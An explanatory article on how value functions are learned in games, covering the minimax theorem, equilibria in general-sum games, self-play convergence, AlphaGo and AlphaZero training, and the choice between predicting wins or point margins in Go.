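# What an AI system should learn to evaluate when there is no win or lose result

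## Value functions, zero-sum games and what changes without them

In machine learning, a value function is a learned function that predicts how well things will turn out from a given situation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned one by predicting the winner from mid-game positions. It had plenty to learn from because every game it played ended with a winner.

Most tasks don't end in a win or a loss. Two negotiators can both end up better off. An essay can be good or only fairly good. Someone who takes career advice may never find out whether different advice would have served them better. A developer who wants a value function for such tasks has to decide what counts as the result it should predict, whose result counts, and how the other parties will act from then on. In games between two players with exactly opposed interests, the rules and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem settle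 these questions. They don't settle them outside such games, and the reasons are simple enough to work out on paper.

### Reward, policy, value function and self-play

Suppose a player teaches herself draughts by playing both sides of the board. She scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. This score is the reward, the number a learning system is trained to maximise. Her habits of play are her policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. In one kind of position, for example, she might advance the left-hand piece seven times in ten. In AI, the policy is usually a neural network.

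After enough games she can also judge from a position how the game will go. If she has reached a position ten times with the dark pieces, and dark won seven of those games and lost three, a fair estimate of its value to dark is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A value function makes that estimate for any position, including ones she has never seen. The number it learns to predict, here the +1 or −1 at the end of each game, is the training target. Because she plays both sides, she is doing self-play, a form of training in which copies of one system play each other and learn from the games.

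Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formally defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the rewards from that state onward, for an agent that follows a particular policy. Rewards can arrive at any step, not only at the end, and a discount factor can make later ones count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

The 0.4 is the position's value under a particular policy, which is how she now plays both sides. If she gets better at defending with the light pieces, the same position becomes worth less to dark. More generally, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) explains that once several agents act in the same environment, each one's value function depends on the policies of all of them. A value function for a game therefore always contains an assumption about the other players, even if it is unstated.

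### A game with one correct value

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Games whose payoffs add up to any other constant work the same way, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006), in *Competition and Coordination*, consider "constant-sum" the more proper name. Tournament chess, for example, awards 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Subtracting half a point from every score makes the total zero without changing either player's incentives.

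In a small example, two players, Row and Column, each choose an option at the same time, and the table gives the amount that Column then pays Row.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row plays 2** | −1 | 1 |

Neither of Row's options is safe by itself. If Row always plays 1, Column answers with 2 and collects 1 every time. Row needs to mix the two at random, and the only problem is finding the right proportion.

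Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, solves games like this by supposing that one player has to announce the proportions in advance. If Row announces that it will play option 1 with probability p, it expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when Column plays option 1, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when Column plays option 2. Column will choose the option that gives Row less, so Row picks p to maximize the smaller of the two amounts. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the best p is where they are equal. Solving 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5, and Row then expects 1/5 whichever option Column chooses.

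If Column announces first instead, the calculation is the same because the table is symmetric. When Column plays option 1 with probability q, Row's two replies have expected payoffs of 3q − 1 and 1 − 2q. Column minimizes the larger of these by choosing q = 2/5, where both equal 1/5. So Row can guarantee at least 1/5, and Column can hold Row to at most 1/5. Neither player does worse by announcing first, which is surprising because revealing a strategy seems like a handicap.

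It is no accident of these four numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. If u(x, y) is Row's expected payoff when Row uses the mixture x and Column uses the mixture y, the minimax theorem states that

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

Both sides of the equation equal the minimax value, the payoff each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does (with the sign reversed for Column). Daskalakis derives the theorem from linear programming, a standard optimisation method, which also gives an efficient way to compute the value.

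The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every finite game has at least one, with any number of players and any payoffs. Many games have several, which causes no problem in two-player zero-sum games, and the proof is short.

Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Row cannot gain by switching from x to x′ against y, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Column, facing x′, cannot gain by switching from y′ to y, and Column gains when Row's payoff falls, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Together these give

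u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

Swapping the roles of the two equilibria in the same argument gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y). All four numbers must be equal, so every equilibrium has the same payoffs. The crossed pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Against y′, no strategy gives Row more than u(x′, y′), and x gives Row exactly that. Against x, Column cannot push Row below u(x, y), and y′ holds Row to exactly that. Game theorists call the equilibrium strategies interchangeable.

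Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, prove the same result and point out that Row can therefore find an equilibrium strategy alone, by working out the highest payoff Row can guarantee. Row doesn't need to guess which equilibrium Column has in mind, because any equilibrium strategy for Row forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for Column.

The argument applies to every position in games such as Go and chess. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) gives a minimax equation for every state of a zero-sum Markov game, which is a game that moves from state to state and may pay rewards on the way. One can find the values by starting with the final positions, whose results are known, then working out the positions just before them, and so on back to the start. If a move leads to the small game in the table, a player considering that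 move can replace the table with its value, 1/5.

So every position has one correct value, even in a game like Go where nobody could ever list them all, and a value function's estimates can be right or wrong. The correct value assumes best play on both sides. If Column plays option 1 every time, Row could earn 2 per round by always playing 1, while the minimax mixture earns only 1/5. Against a weaker player, the minimax value is therefore a lower bound, and a position may be worth much more.

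### A game with three

In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to a fixed total, so both players can gain or both can lose. The standard example is the "battle of the sexes", shown below with the payoffs from *Computing Mixed Nash Equilibrium* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the theatre and the second prefers football. They cannot talk beforehand. Each cell lists the first friend's payoff first.

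| | Second goes to theatre | Second goes to football |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes to theatre** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First goes to football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both go to the theatre, neither gains by going elsewhere alone, so this is an equilibrium, worth 2 to the first friend. Both going to football is another, worth 1 to the first friend. In the third, each friend chooses at random. If the first friend goes to the theatre with probability p, the second expects p from the theatre and 2(1 − p) from football, which are equal at p = 2/3. If the second friend goes to the theatre with probability q, the first expects 2q from the theatre and 1 − q from football, which are equal at q = 1/3. With these probabilities, the friends meet at the theatre 2/9 of the time, meet at football 2/9 of the time, and miss each other 5/9 of the time. The first friend therefore expects 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3.

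So the same evening is worth 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. If the first friend follows one equilibrium and goes to the theatre while the second follows another and goes to the football, both get 0.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable. He defined each player's upper and lower values as the best and worst payoffs that the player receives across the equilibria. A player has a value only if the two are equal. For the first friend, the upper value is 2 and the lower value is 2/3. Interchangeable equilibria do not guarantee that a player has a value. In another of Nash's examples, each player's choice determines only the other player's payoff, which is 0 or 1. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, so the game is solvable, but a player's payoff can be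 anything between 0 and 1.

This matters when the evening is part of a longer game. Suppose the first friend has a standing invitation to a dinner worth a sure 1.5. The friend should decline the dinner if the evening out is worth 2, and accept it if the evening out is worth 1 or 2/3. In the zero-sum game, a player could replace the whole table with 1/5. Here there are three candidate values, and the payoffs don't determine which one to use. Learning methods that replace a game with an equilibrium payoff therefore need a further rule for choosing the equilibrium.

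The first friend can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3, whatever the second friend does, by going to the theatre with probability 1/3. A value function could learn this guarantee, but it is a sensible estimate only if the second friend is trying to minimize the first friend's payoff, and the second friend wants company too. If both play for their guarantees, the second goes to the theatre with probability 2/3, and the first would do better to go there every time, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Cautious play by both is therefore not an equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff were equal because each player was trying to minimize the other's payoff.

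If the friends can communicate, they can agree to let a coin they both see decide. Each then expects a payoff of 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Murphy considers this even split the game's only fair outcome.

In practice, people may favour one equilibrium over another. Nash included a variant of this game in which both players lose something when they fail to match, and noted that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of its equilibria. That tendency is evidence about the people tested, so a value function could learn it from data on their play but not from the payoff table.

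### Why "zero-sum" is not enough

Fixing the total payoff does not solve the problem. Suppose we add a bystander to the friends' evening who has no choices to make and loses whatever the friends gain in total, which is 3 if they meet and nothing if they miss each other. The three payoffs now add up to zero in every cell, so this is a three-player zero-sum game. But the friends' choices and payoffs are unchanged, so the same three equilibria remain, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 to the first friend. If the friends follow different equilibria and miss each other, both still get 0.

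The same trick works on any game. Belavkin (2010), in *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games*, adds a passive player of this kind, with a single strategy, and uses the transformed game to argue that an equilibrium always exists. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) adds a player whose payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's and who controls only some imaginary subsidies, and also concludes that equilibria exist. But proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't give a value function the single payoff it needs, because a fixed total provides one only when there are two players.

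Von Neumann and his co-author Oskar Morgenstern had already identified the reason, as *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) recounts: with three players, some can form a coalition against the rest. Two players in a zero-sum game have nobody to combine against. In the example, the friends are in effect a coalition of two. They share an interest in taking 3 from the bystander but compete over how to split it.

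Computation gets harder as well. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows how to convert any two-player general-sum Markov game in which the players take turns into a three-player zero-sum one, so that a coarse correlated equilibrium of the new game gives one for the original. This kind of equilibrium is looser than Nash's because players may follow a shared random signal, as the friends did with their coin, provided no one gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Even so, finding one in strategies that depend only on the current state is PPAD-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for problems in that class. Adding a third player therefore removes the general guarantee that a zero-sum game can be solved efficiently, though some three-player games still can be. Daskalakis sets his students the exercise of finding an efficient algorithm for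 one-shot three-player zero-sum games that consist of separate games between each pair.

### What self-play converges to

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play has a fixed number to aim at, and some methods provably reach it. The oldest is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the mixture of options the other has used so far. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, explains that this method is guaranteed to converge in zero-sum games but not in games in general. The memory of past play is important because a learner that trains only against its latest copy at rock-paper-scissors will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly define self-play to include games against past versions as well as current copies.

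For Markov games, Bai and colleagues give self-play algorithms that find an approximate equilibrium, and they bound the number of games needed. If there are S states and the two players have A and B actions, the number of games their better algorithm needs grows with S(A + B), compared with S²AB for the best earlier method. They also show that learning the best reply to one fixed, unknown opponent can be computationally harder than learning the equilibrium. These theorems apply to games small enough to store in a table, and Go is far too large for that. No such theorem covers AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which used self-play with a neural network.

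The two small games show the difference between the classes. Suppose both players adjust their probabilities in tiny steps, each in whatever direction raises their own payoff, a rule that Murphy analyses for games of this size. In the zero-sum game, Row's payoff is 1/5 + 5(p − 2/5)(q − 2/5), so Row raises p whenever q is above 2/5, and Column lowers q whenever p is above 2/5. The two probabilities circle the equilibrium if they start near it, and never settle. But over each full cycle both probabilities average 2/5 and Row's payoff averages 1/5, so a value function that learned from the whole history of play would end up with the correct value.

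In the friends' game the same rule does settle. The first friend raises p whenever q is above 1/3, and the second raises q whenever p is above 2/3. Together, these adjustments move p + q further from 1 unless it starts there. If p + q starts above 1, the friends end up at the theatre, and a value function for the first friend converges to 2. If it starts below 1, both end up at the football and the value function converges to 1. If it starts at exactly 1, as when both friends begin by tossing a coin, the rule leads to the mixed equilibrium and a value of 2/3, though even slight noise would push them off that path. None of these results is a mistake, but a first friend from a run that ended at the theatre will score 0 every evening when paired with a second friend from a run that ended at the football.

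Learning is even less stable in other general-sum games. Murphy notes that the step-by-step rule may not converge; if it does, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, but which one depends on the game and the starting point. A variant that takes small steps when winning and large ones when losing always converges in games with two players and two actions each. Fictitious play can also fail to converge, and *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* has a section on a class of non-zero-sum games in which it fails. The general guarantee is weaker. If every player uses a no-regret learning method, meaning that in the long run no single fixed action would have given the player a better average result, then their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium in that set gives the minimax value. In the friends' game, the set includes all three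 Nash equilibria and the shared coin, so the guarantee allows an average payoff of 2, 1.5, 1 or 2/3. Adding the bystander to make the totals zero changes none of this, because the bystander has nothing to learn.

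## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: learning to predict who wins

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves each turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). No computer can work backwards from all the final positions to find the minimax value of earlier ones, so a Go program has to search some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this combination of search and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Chess programmers built their evaluation functions largely by hand, with points for each piece and adjustments for things like king safety. In Go, programmers had more success playing random games from a position and counting the wins than writing evaluation functions by hand, but their programs stayed at amateur level for years.

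AlphaGo learned its evaluation function, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

The first published version of AlphaGo had two neural networks. Its policy network learned to imitate human experts' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning, and its value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. In 2017 DeepMind replaced this with AlphaGo Zero, a simpler system that used a single network and no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver,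 Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

### The training loop

The network takes a position s and produces two outputs, p and v. The first is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The second is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters, θ, start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training repeats these steps:

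1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which uses p to decide which moves to look at and v to judge the positions they lead to. The search produces its own list of move probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. The program picks its move according to π.
2. When the game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules. The result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
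3. The program stores every position from the game together with its π and z. If Black won, z is +1 for every position with Black to move and −1 for every position with White to move.
4. The training algorithm draws a random batch of stored positions and adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

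The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalizes the difference between the result z and the network's prediction v. For the draughts position that dark won seven times out of ten, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − v)² + 0.3(−1 − v)², which is smallest at v = 0.4, the average of the ten results. In Go, most mid-game positions never occur twice, so the network has to estimate this average from similar positions.

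The term −π·log p compares the network's move probabilities (p) with those from the search (π). It is minus the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for each move times the logarithm of the network's probability for that move. If the search gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the network gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the term is about 0.89. If the network matches the search exactly, the term falls to its minimum of about 0.80. The network thus learns to immediately suggest moves that the search needed hundreds of simulated lines of play to find, which gives the next search a better starting point.

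The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the games it trained on.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues weight the squared prediction error and the move term equally, which they consider reasonable because the result is always −1 or +1. If scores were in the hundreds, the squared error would far outweigh the move term, and the designers would have to choose a scale.

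AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialized processors. It overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after about four hours.

### A search tree in which the value changes sign

Since v always describes the prospects of the player to move, its sign has to change with every turn. If White is to move in a position worth +0.2 to White, that position is worth −0.2 to Black. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the rule for the correct value of a position. Leaving out their discount factor, it is

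V(s) = max over moves a of [R(s, a) − V(s′)].

Here s′ is the position after move a, and R(s, a) is the result if that move ends the game and 0 otherwise. The minus sign replaces the separate "max" and "min" of the minimax calculation.

Suppose that Black can play A or B and White has two replies to each. After White's reply it is Black's turn again, and the network gives these values:

| Black's move | White's reply | Value to Black |
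|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +0.8 |
| A | A2 | −0.2 |
| B | B1 | +0.3 |
| B | B2 | +0.1 |

After A, White's replies are worth −0.8 and +0.2 to White, so White chooses A2. After B, they are worth −0.3 and −0.1, so White chooses B2. Changing the sign again gives Black's values: −0.2 for A and +0.1 for B. Black should play B, even though A could lead to the best position for Black in the table.

AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search reaches a similar answer by averaging. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus that favours moves with a high probability in p and few visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, it takes v from the network and includes it in the averages along the path, changing the sign at each turn. If it reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of v.

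If the search had tried all four lines equally often, A would average 0.3 for Black and B 0.2, so A would look better. But A2 and B2 have better averages for White, so the search visits them more and more. Once nine in ten visits to A and B go to these replies, A averages 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.10 and B averages 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12. (The real averages also include the network's estimates for the positions straight after A and B.) Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper that a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas a strict minimax search passes the largest ones up to the top of the tree.

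### What the result contributes

The result z is the only part of the training loop that comes from outside the network, since the search probabilities π depend on the network's own outputs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as becoming "its own teacher", but without results, training could settle on any values. For instance, if the network gave every position a value of 0, a search that never used a final score would also find 0 everywhere. The two would agree perfectly, but both would differ from the result of a lost game, which is scored −1.

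Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose rules that gave every game a result. Human players stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which can score any final board, and it stopped games after 722 moves. To save computing time, it also resigned games that looked clearly lost. The result recorded for a resigned game depends on the program's own estimate, so DeepMind turned resignation off in a tenth of the games and used them to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

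One player's z is the other's with the sign reversed, so a single number is enough for both players. The same network can evaluate positions for Black and for White, and every game provides training data for both sides. This doesn't work for the friends' evening out, because when the first friend gets 2 at the theatre, the second gets 1 rather than −2. A network for that game would need a separate prediction for each friend, and a search would have to keep track of both.

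Because each game has a clear result, a copy of the system can also stand in for the opponent. The same search chooses the moves for both sides, in the training games and within the search tree. This is a sensible way to look for a minimax strategy, which guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so the developers don't need to know whom the program will face.

AlphaGo Zero's predictions still describe games between copies of itself. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network, with the same design, on games by human experts. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting both the outcomes of professional games and the moves humans made. Yet the self-trained AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Which network was better therefore depended on whether it was used to predict the winner of a professional game or to play.

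### The value of a draw

AlphaGo Zero estimates the probability of winning. Its network outputs a value v between -1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When every game ends in a win or a loss, the probability of winning is (1 + v)/2, so a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance. AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome instead, because chess and shogi can end in draws. If a draw counts as 0, the expected outcome is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. A value of 0 can then mean a certain draw or an equal chance of winning and losing.

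Silver and colleagues suggested that Go's binary results "may help neural network training", and they mentioned draws when explaining why chess and shogi might suit the method less well. They did not test the idea separately. If draws did make learning harder, AlphaZero still learned chess well enough to beat Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

Scoring a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss is a choice, and so is deciding which games are drawn. In modern chess, stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is a draw. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, note that it was a win in shatranj, an early form of chess. They trained AlphaZero on a variant that restores the old rule, and 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. They consider this figure inflated, because AlphaZero often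 gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Both counted as +1, so the scoring did not favor checkmate. A slow win also counted as much as a quick one, and in another variant, in which players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero sometimes took its own queen in a winning position.

Changing the value of a draw can also make chess no longer zero-sum. Under normal scoring, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 64 to 36 in a match of 100 games, which produced 100 points in total. Under football's system of 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws would have given it 156 points and Stockfish 72, a total of 228. The total would have been 300 if every game had been decisive, because a decisive game gives the two players 3 points between them and a draw gives them only 2.

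Suppose White can either force a draw or enter a sharp line that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. Under normal scoring, the sharp line is worth 0.4 points to White and the draw 0.5, so White takes the draw. Under football scoring, the sharp line is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points to White and the draw 1, so White should take the risk. Black's expected score also rises, from 1 point to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A move can never benefit both players in a zero-sum game. The players might even agree to win one game each, which would earn them 3 points each instead of the 2 they would get from two draws.

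If a win scores 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, the network has to predict each side's score separately, because one doesn't determine the other. When White expects 1 point, Black may also expect 1, because a draw is certain, or may expect 2, because White wins a third of the time and loses the rest. Scoring a draw as −0.2 for White and +0.2 for Black, to make up for White's advantage of moving first, would change how both sides play. But the two scores would still add up to zero, so the search could still get one side's score by changing the sign of the other's.

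### Errors that a perfect signal leaves

A program can win games even when some of its value estimates are wrong. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check the value estimate for every legal position against the correct answer. The program soon played perfectly, but in about 4% of positions the squared error of its value estimate was above 3, out of a possible 4. In some of these positions, the network recommended the winning move but predicted a loss.

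The cause is partly the loss function, which has one term for the value and another for the moves but none that requires the two to agree. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. A version that trained from random starting positions, and so covered more of the game, had very accurate values, but these still implied different moves from the ones its policy favoured.

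To look for such errors in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst, which led it into neglected parts of the game. After 100,000 games of Connect Four, they had more than 50,000 late positions with large value errors, averaging 2.36. A network that output 0 for every position would have an error of at most 1. Because the researchers searched for bad cases, these positions don't show how often such errors occur in normal play. A modified training method reduced the average error on these positions to 1.29. It sometimes chose moves by looking one step ahead with the value network, and it added rotated or mirrored positions for which the network had given inconsistent values.

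In normal play, the search hides these faults because it looks ahead from a misjudged position to later ones. A developer who only wants a good player may never notice them, but anyone who wants to use the value function alone to evaluate positions has to check it separately. Even superhuman Go systems can lose to unusual play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that beat such systems this way, although amateurs can defeat those programs.

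### Self-play without tree search

Several 2026 papers drop the tree search from training. Boige and colleagues train only a value network and use the sign-changing formula directly. In the example above, suppose the network values the position after A at +0.2 for White and the position after B at −0.1. The training target for the current position is then the larger of −0.2 and +0.1, which is +0.1. The result of the game directly sets the target only at the last move, and its effect spreads backwards one move at a time as training continues.

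A network that learns from its own estimates can amplify its mistakes, but this did not happen in 20 training runs on Connect Four and 20 on Hex, a board game about connecting two opposite sides. Boige and colleagues checked the network's values against perfect solvers and found that they were more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. They hypothesize that the alternating signs may help, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier.

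The difference in training targets may also explain part of the gap in accuracy. AlphaZero labels a position with the result of the game that followed, so a won position is labeled −1 if the player later blunders and loses. The one-step target instead assumes that the player makes the best available move, as the minimax value does.

More accurate values did not always lead to stronger play. Looking just one move ahead, the new program beat AlphaZero running 512 simulations at Hex, averaging 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1, but lost slightly at Connect Four, averaging −0.09. At Othello and at Go on a small 9×9 board, it was weaker than an AlphaZero-style program that used search. That program became stronger in both games when it used the new values and kept its search.

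*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) used a related method on the full 19×19 board. Its program, QZero, trained for five months on seven graphics processors and reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. A single network estimates the value of every move for both players, again with alternating signs, though its reward also grows a little with the winning margin. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to remove look-ahead search from training.

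QZero replaces the tree search, but it still needs the final result of each game. Its network starts out random, and learning from random estimates may never lead to improvement. Liu and Wang therefore begin with an "ignition" stage, in which the network learns directly from each game's final result, scored +5 or −5.

### When the result is missing

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call their approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which both players can see everything. They also list the built-in knowledge that a developer would have to replace for a different game, including the rules and the scoring method. Suppose the developer wants to use the training loop on a lease negotiation between a tenant and a landlord. The program needs a value for z when the conversation ends.

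The result of a rent negotiation is hard to define. The agreed rent is easy to record, but the tenant may care more about repairs, and it could take a year to find out whether the landlord makes them. If the talks fail, the outcome depends on what other flats and tenants are available. The network will learn to predict whatever number the developer chooses as the result, and any such number will leave some of this out.

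A value function for lease negotiations could predict the tenant's outcome, the landlord's, their sum or the difference between them, and each choice would lead to different negotiating behaviour. A lower rent helps the tenant at the landlord's expense, but a longer lease might suit them both. So, unlike in Go, reversing the sign of one party's outcome doesn't give the other's.

A system that negotiates leases for tenants must predict how landlords will negotiate. A copy of the system can play the landlord in training, but the system's values will then be accurate only for landlords who negotiate as the copy does. In Go, a minimax strategy is safe even against an opponent who plays unexpectedly. But a tenant's program that predicts the landlord's behavior wrongly may hold out for terms that no real landlord would offer, and lose a lease that both sides wanted.

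## Go scored by points: winning or winning by more

At the end of a Go game, each player counts the points they occupy or surround, White adds a few more (the komi) as compensation for moving second, and the higher total wins. So a developer can train a value function to predict either the winner or the margin in points.

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves. The first is sure to win by 1 point. The second wins by 20 points 70% of the time and loses by 10 points the rest of the time.

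| | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe move** | 100% | 1 |
| **Risky move** | 70% | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 |

A value function that predicts the winner favours the safe move, and one that predicts the margin favours the risky move.

With perfect play, the two targets would never conflict. Go has no element of chance, so best play from any position leads to one fixed margin, and if any move wins, the move with the largest guaranteed margin also wins. The 70% in the example reflects the player's uncertainty about the rest of the game. Every real Go program has this uncertainty, and Go programmers have long held that training on the margin "does not work".

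### A program trained on the margin

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues tested this belief on a 9×9 board in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022). They started from SAI, a program that learns from wins and losses and is based on Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. They kept SAI's training process but replaced the win or loss with the score difference, and called the result Leela Zero Score.

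After 1.4 million games of self-play, Leela Zero Score played sensible Go but lost 14–1 to a strong amateur. SAI had beaten a professional after a similar amount of training.

Pasqualini and colleagues measured the gap by running 207 matches of 20 games each between Leela Zero Score's networks and SAI networks of known strength. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For most of the training run, Leela Zero Score was about 1,500 points behind SAI networks that had played the same number of games, which implies odds of 10^(1500/400), or about 5,600 to 1, against it. These odds are calculated from the rating formula and were not tested directly, but the gap is too large to be an accident of a few matches. Longer training was not closing it either. The last enlargement of the network came at 900,000 games, and the next 400,000 games brought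 no real improvement.

The amateur also found that the program would not give up points to improve its chances of winning, and that in balanced positions it tried to take more than the position allowed.

### When to seek variance

In a later version of the paper, Pasqualini and colleagues use games of chance to explain this weakness. A player who wants to win should seek variance in the score when behind and avoid it when ahead, while a player who wants the highest average score has no reason to care about variance.

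The effect is easy to calculate if the final margin follows a normal distribution:

| Situation | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, quiet move | −2 | 4 | 31% |
| Behind, wild move | −3 | 10 | 38% |
| Ahead, normal move | +2 | 4 | 69% |
| Ahead, solid move | +1 | 1 | 84% |

In both situations, the move more likely to win the game gives up a point on average, so a program trained on the margin chooses the other move.

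Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that an unclear position in Go acts like a roll of the dice, because the program can only estimate its outcome. The less clear the position is, they suggest, the more the score can vary. They tested this idea on AlphaZero-like software with a human expert's help.

The margin can be the better target. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) describes 100 games of Carcassonne, a tile-laying board game, between two tree-search programs. One scored its simulated games as +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and the other used the difference in points. The second program won 93 games and lost 6. With only 400 simulations, the extra detail in the points difference may have helped more than matching the goal of winning exactly.

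Points decide the winner in Carcassonne and Go, but not in StarCraft, a real-time strategy game that keeps a running score. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent trained to raise this score could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best opportunity to win. But an agent trained only on wins and losses did relatively poorly against a difficult opponent, and a hand-designed reward worked better.

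### Learning the margin from wins and losses

A program trained only on who won starts to give points away once it is almost certain to win, because nearly every move then has the same value. AlphaGo did this in endgames. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020) that such moves can occasionally lose the lead and change the result. The moves also make the program a poor guide for a student who wants to know the best move.

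Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, get around this by having the network predict a curve instead of a single winning chance. The curve gives the player's chance of winning if the player received x extra points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the player's expected lead, including komi, and β describes how certain that lead is. A negative x is a handicap, so the curve's value at x = −10 is the chance of winning by more than 10 points.

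Each training game still supplies only a win or a loss. To learn the whole curve, SAI plays with many values of komi. It also returns to positions in the middle of earlier games, changes the komi so that the two sides look even, and plays on. In earlier tests on a 7×7 board, its estimates near the end of a game were typically within half a point of the true margin.

If β is 0.5, a player who leads by 20 points has a 99.995% chance of winning. A mistake that loses 5 points lowers that chance to 99.94%, a difference that a search could easily miss. But if the search subtracts 20 points from the player's score before comparing moves, the same mistake lowers the chance from 50% to 8%.

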